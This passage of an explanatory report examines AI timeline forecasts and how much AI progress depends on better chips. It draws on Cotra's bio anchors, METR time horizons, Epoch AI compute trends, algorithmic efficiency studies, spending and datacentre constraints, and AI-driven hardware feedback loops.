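- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a million-fold.
- After 2025, spending on the largest run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

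Her price trend makes computing 16 times cheaper in a decade, which is within the 10-to-100 range, and would take about 50 years to reach her ceiling. If the ceiling were only 100-fold, as in Dettmers's forecast, prices would follow the same path for the first 17 years. So the choice of ceiling has little effect on her forecast for the mid-2030s, though it matters a lot for the second half of the century.

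The model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030 and 47% by 2050. In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to earlier dates, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She did so because AI was progressing faster than she had expected, she thought training with short horizons might be enough, and she had lowered her threshold for calling AI transformative.

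*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected algorithms to become roughly 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Combined with the growth in computing, the later estimate makes training 10.7 times as effective each year, compared with the 3.6 times she expected. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and then assumed slower progress. She had also warned that she had researched algorithms less than any other part of the model.

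When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. That date is no more reliable than the anchors, but the correction shows that the forecast depended little on chips. The original assumption about hardware prices held up well, yet the original date was decades later than most forecasters now expect.

### What systems on existing chips can do

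AI systems can now do software work that takes people many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In spring 2026, it measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

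AIs can do much larger software projects when the result is easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that she soon found her January 2026 forecasts about software engineering much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) collects conflicting estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic's employees put the speedup at 4-fold in April 2026, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated a 1.7-fold speedup for AI research as a whole.

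Work that is hard to check is a bigger gap. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 is as good as human experts at judging which research ideas will work, but only on tasks whose outcome can be verified. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is working out how to do things they have never done before. He also thinks a real AGI must keep learning while it works, by changing its own weights. A system that still makes "silly" mistakes would not meet Dettmers's definition, however many hours of work it could do.

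Faster chips would let today's models answer sooner and more cheaply, but speed alone seems unlikely to fix these problems. A model that can't learn from its mistakes still couldn't if it ran ten times faster. More training might fix them, and better chips would make that training cheaper. Better hardware may therefore be part of what we need to train an AGI, though we probably don't need it to run one.

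### Is the method wrong?

Some researchers think more training won't be enough either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text is the wrong route to human-level intelligence and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. Byrnes is quite confident that an AI as good at science as von Neumann will require important new ideas. He is less sure that weaker kinds of AGI need them, since a very large language model might get there by brute force.

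The record since 2020 favours the other side so far. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, larger training runs have kept improving models fairly predictably, without the change of method that critics of Cotra's report expected. The biggest surprise was a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computing while answering. But steady progress on tests doesn't show that the same method will lead to AGI. If LeCun is right, a 100-fold gain in hardware would not produce AGI by itself, although it would make experiments with other methods cheaper.

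### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, counts an AI as AGI if it matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

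| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Someone can afford to train a transformative model | 50% by 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 35% by 2036, 60% by 2050 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI does nearly all work at human cost, on a large scale | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
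| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, later in 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In a simple version of the group's later model, the speedup from AI, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the speedup is 2-fold now, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speedup is only 1.2-fold, near the top of METR's range, it has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 33 months.

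So a large disagreement about how useful AI is today changes this forecast by only a year. The doubling time matters more, but it is estimated from surveys and subjective impressions from a short period. The forecasts in the group's later update also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or voluntary pauses would push the dates back.

Some people who follow this work closely don't expect AGI that soon. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

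## If chips stopped improving, how much would AI progress slow?

AI progress in recent years would probably have been an eighth to a quarter slower if chips had stopped improving. Companies got most of their extra computing power by using more chips and running them for longer. A standstill would slow progress more over the next decade, because spending on AI can't keep tripling every year.

### Where the extra computing came from

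The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (uncertainty range 4- to 6-fold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI has also broken down this kind of growth by cause, using 63 models released since 2018 that were each among the ten largest of their time. The shares in the table are calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates because the causes multiply together.

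| What grew | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 33% |

Together, the rates imply that training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a little below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some details are missing for some models. Without faster chips, it would have grown only 2.6-fold a year, or about 120-fold over five years instead of 650-fold.

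Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs, because a run that starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. Beyond a certain length, starting later with a shorter run gives a better result. In a simple model where these advantages together grow at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold and budgets 3.5-fold, the best run lasts about four and a half months. If chips stopped improving, it would last about five months, and if budgets also stopped growing, about eleven. Longer runs would make up for part of a hardware standstill. Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips.

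At 4.5-fold a year, which lies between Epoch AI's two estimates, a 100-fold gain takes

log 100 ÷ log 4.5 = 3.1 years

and a 10-fold gain takes about a year and a half. So the whole of Dettmers's 100-fold headroom is worth about three years of recent growth in training compute. Ten more years at that pace would multiply compute 3.4 million times, which no forecast of chip performance comes near.

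### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of the debate concerns a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who fitted a trend to hundreds of language models. They found that the computing needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, though their fitted trend gives 2.8-fold.

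Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to perform as well as before. Most improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because their benefits overlap.

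Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the transformer's advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds 3.7-fold, and the other improvements add 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

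The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. But it is plausible that big developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress was worth perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period.

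Higher estimates usually count more kinds of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a 3-fold yearly gain in training by another 3-fold gain from work done after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, for a total of 9-fold a year. The second factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic. Some of these gains are hard to repeat. By one estimate, teaching models to reason at length before answering was worth a 10-fold increase in training compute, but it made them more expensive to run.

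The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls even faster, dropping 5- to 10-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Algorithms account for only part of this drop, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits.

### Slower computing may mean slower algorithms

Researchers need computing to test new algorithms, so if chips stopped improving, software progress could slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect by assuming that algorithmic progress depends only on the computing available for experiments. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing also grew at a steady rate. Under the paper's assumption, halving the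 growth rate of computing would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

If better chips supply 27% of the growth in computing, then without further improvement in chips, computing would take nearly ten months to double rather than seven. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year even as computing growth slowed, overall progress would slow by only an eighth. The 3.5-fold figure is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate and is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

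They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in the same way. Time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same line in both families, though the line flattened a little at the top. They don't consider this decisive. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in computing would cause longer delays.

Even if chips keep improving, OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. In the model, this delays AI agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Agents that succeed at those tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend would suggest. Accounting for the contribution of human researchers barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still slows growth in the length of tasks agents can complete by about 45%. But the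 model assumes that AI systems doing research can't make rapid progress without more computing, and some forecasters expect that they will.

### Money

Chip improvements account for more of the growth in computing power when spending grows more slowly. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, this improvement accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computing power. If spending grows 20% a year, it accounts for more than two thirds, and if spending is flat, it accounts for all of it.

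That point may not be far off. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and datacentres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and chips improve 49% a year, companies would have to raise spending 2.7-fold annually to keep computing power growing 4-fold a year. Spending would then reach about $7 trillion in 2029, which only an enormous economic boom could pay for.

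Borrowing is already becoming important. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. At the end of 2025 they probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as everyone else. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that any further slowdown may be temporary, lasting until Rubin chips ship in volume.

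### Electricity, chips and construction

OpenAI's datacentre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its computing power rose about 17-fold. If its chips had stayed as efficient as in 2023, that much computing would have taken 3.4 gigawatts. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, so if chips stopped getting more efficient, electricity would soon limit AI much more.

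Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand has also exceeded supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so customers who rent don't automatically benefit when chips improve.

Larger projects also take longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Their estimates of the delays are:

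| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new datacentre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large datacentre and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

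Edelman and Ho expect investors to wait for the returns on one project before paying for a much larger one. A simple extrapolation puts OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but such waiting would delay it to about 2035. They acknowledge that the effect could be half as large, and that investors might not wait if better tests let them judge a model's value earlier.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in the leading companies' budgets yet. Edelman and Ho assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Some construction has also gone faster than expected. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion datacentre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing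 power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site. Their argument still seems right for the 2030s, because chip factories take more than a few months to build.

Better chips avoid much of this delay. To get 100 times as much computing from the same kind of chip, a company needs 100 times as many chips, which requires new factories and power plants. If each chip does 100 times as much for the same price and power, the company can replace the chips in its existing buildings.

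### A decade on a fixed budget

The table shows how much progress a developer would make over ten years if it spent the same amount on computing every year. The unit is one year of progress at the recent pace, meaning 4.5 times as much training compute and algorithms that are 3.5 times as efficient, or about a 16-fold gain overall. The last column follows Whitfill and colleagues in assuming that algorithmic progress depends on the growth of computing.

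| Hardware gain over the decade | If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year | If algorithms improve only as computing grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years of progress | close to none |
| 10-fold | 5.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 100-fold | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |

A decade on a fixed budget would therefore bring much less progress than a decade at the recent pace, even if hardware improved 100-fold. The difference between a 10-fold and a 100-fold improvement equals only about 10 to 18 months of recent progress, so it matters much less than whether algorithms can keep improving without more computing.

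The bottom left figure probably applies if AI researchers find ways to learn more from small experiments. The top right figure is too pessimistic to take literally, because algorithms in Whitfill and colleagues' model keep improving even when computing power stays constant, though more and more slowly.

The table also leaves out some gains that don't need better chips. Flat spending still adds to a company's stock of chips. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, keeping purchases flat would triple the total before the oldest chips wore out. Prices could also fall. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, largely because Google pays closer to the cost of production. Companies could also shift computing from customers to research. OpenAI used only about half of its computing for research and training in 2025,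 according to Epoch AI, so it could at most double that share if it stopped serving customers.

If the 49% trend lasted ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing, which is in the upper half of the 10-to-100 range. But the trend is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, because it comes from only three years of data and mostly reflects one change of chip generation. Computing per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

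### Can AI speed up its own hardware?

All these calculations assume that people keep doing most of the research. Forethought describes three feedback loops that could change this:

- **Software:** AI writes better training algorithms and produces better training data.
- **Chip technology:** AI does the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories that make them.

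Forethought estimates that software has the most room to improve, about 12 orders of magnitude. Matching the efficiency of human learning would provide 5 of these, since the estimate starts from a future model trained with 10^29 FLOP and puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24. Learning from better material than people do, with better algorithms than the brain's, would add another 4 to 10, which puts the midpoint of the total at 12. Most of this is guesswork, and the first 5 orders would shrink to 3 if matching a brain takes 10^17 operations per second instead of 10^15.

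Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth. It assumes that AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power could then multiply the energy supply about 3,000-fold. AI has already used up some of the first factor, because it now draws tens of gigawatts, which is closer to 1% of the world's electricity. Forethought is estimating how far progress could go, and it deliberately sets aside the human and economic obstacles that determine how fast.

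AI already helps design chips, but the measured gains are modest. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported that a learning program could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method on several generations of its own AI chips. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods did as well or better, and Google objected that Kahng's team had not trained the program beforehand. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a future chip. AlphaEvolve also made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

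Factories limit how much faster the work beyond chip design can go. A wafer spends roughly three months in production. A new manufacturing process needs many rounds of test wafers, and each round has to go through the machines before engineers learn whether a change worked. New machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive after they are ordered. AI could choose better experiments and simulate some of them, but physical steps such as growing a chemical layer would still take longer than running a program.

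Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, half for design and half for manufacturing and testing. If AI made design ten times as fast, each generation would take 1.1 years. If each generation still brought the same improvement, the recent 13-fold gain per decade in computing per joule would become about 100-fold. Even instant design could only double the pace, because manufacturing and testing would still take a year. Faster progress would also bring chips to the limits of ordinary circuits sooner.

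Chip production could grow explosively only if robots sped up factory construction. Such growth looks unlikely to affect much of the hardware in use by the mid-2030s, because a chip factory takes four to five years to build and robots would first have to become good at building one.

### Diminishing returns

AI researchers would also be looking for improvements that are getting harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A large supply of AI labour could therefore be used up just maintaining the present pace.

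The same problem could stop the software loop. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which doubling both researchers and computing power for experiments eventually makes algorithms 2^0.95, or 1.93, times as efficient. Labour accounts for about two thirds of that effect on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips would make algorithms about 1.56 times as efficient. The company could then run 1.56 times as many AI researchers, which would make algorithms another 1.32 times as efficient. Each further gain would be smaller, and all the gains together would make algorithms about 3.4 times as efficient.

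But the result depends heavily on the role of experiments. If only labour mattered, the same formula would give about a 500,000-fold gain before the loop died out, and with an exponent of 1 or more it would never die out. An estimate from one company isn't enough to tell which of these cases is right.

Chip progress probably depends more on experiments and factories than software progress does, so extra AI researchers would achieve less on their own. The economists' figure is still compatible with a faster pace if AI multiplies research labour far more than 18-fold, but the additional designs would have to wait for the same machines.
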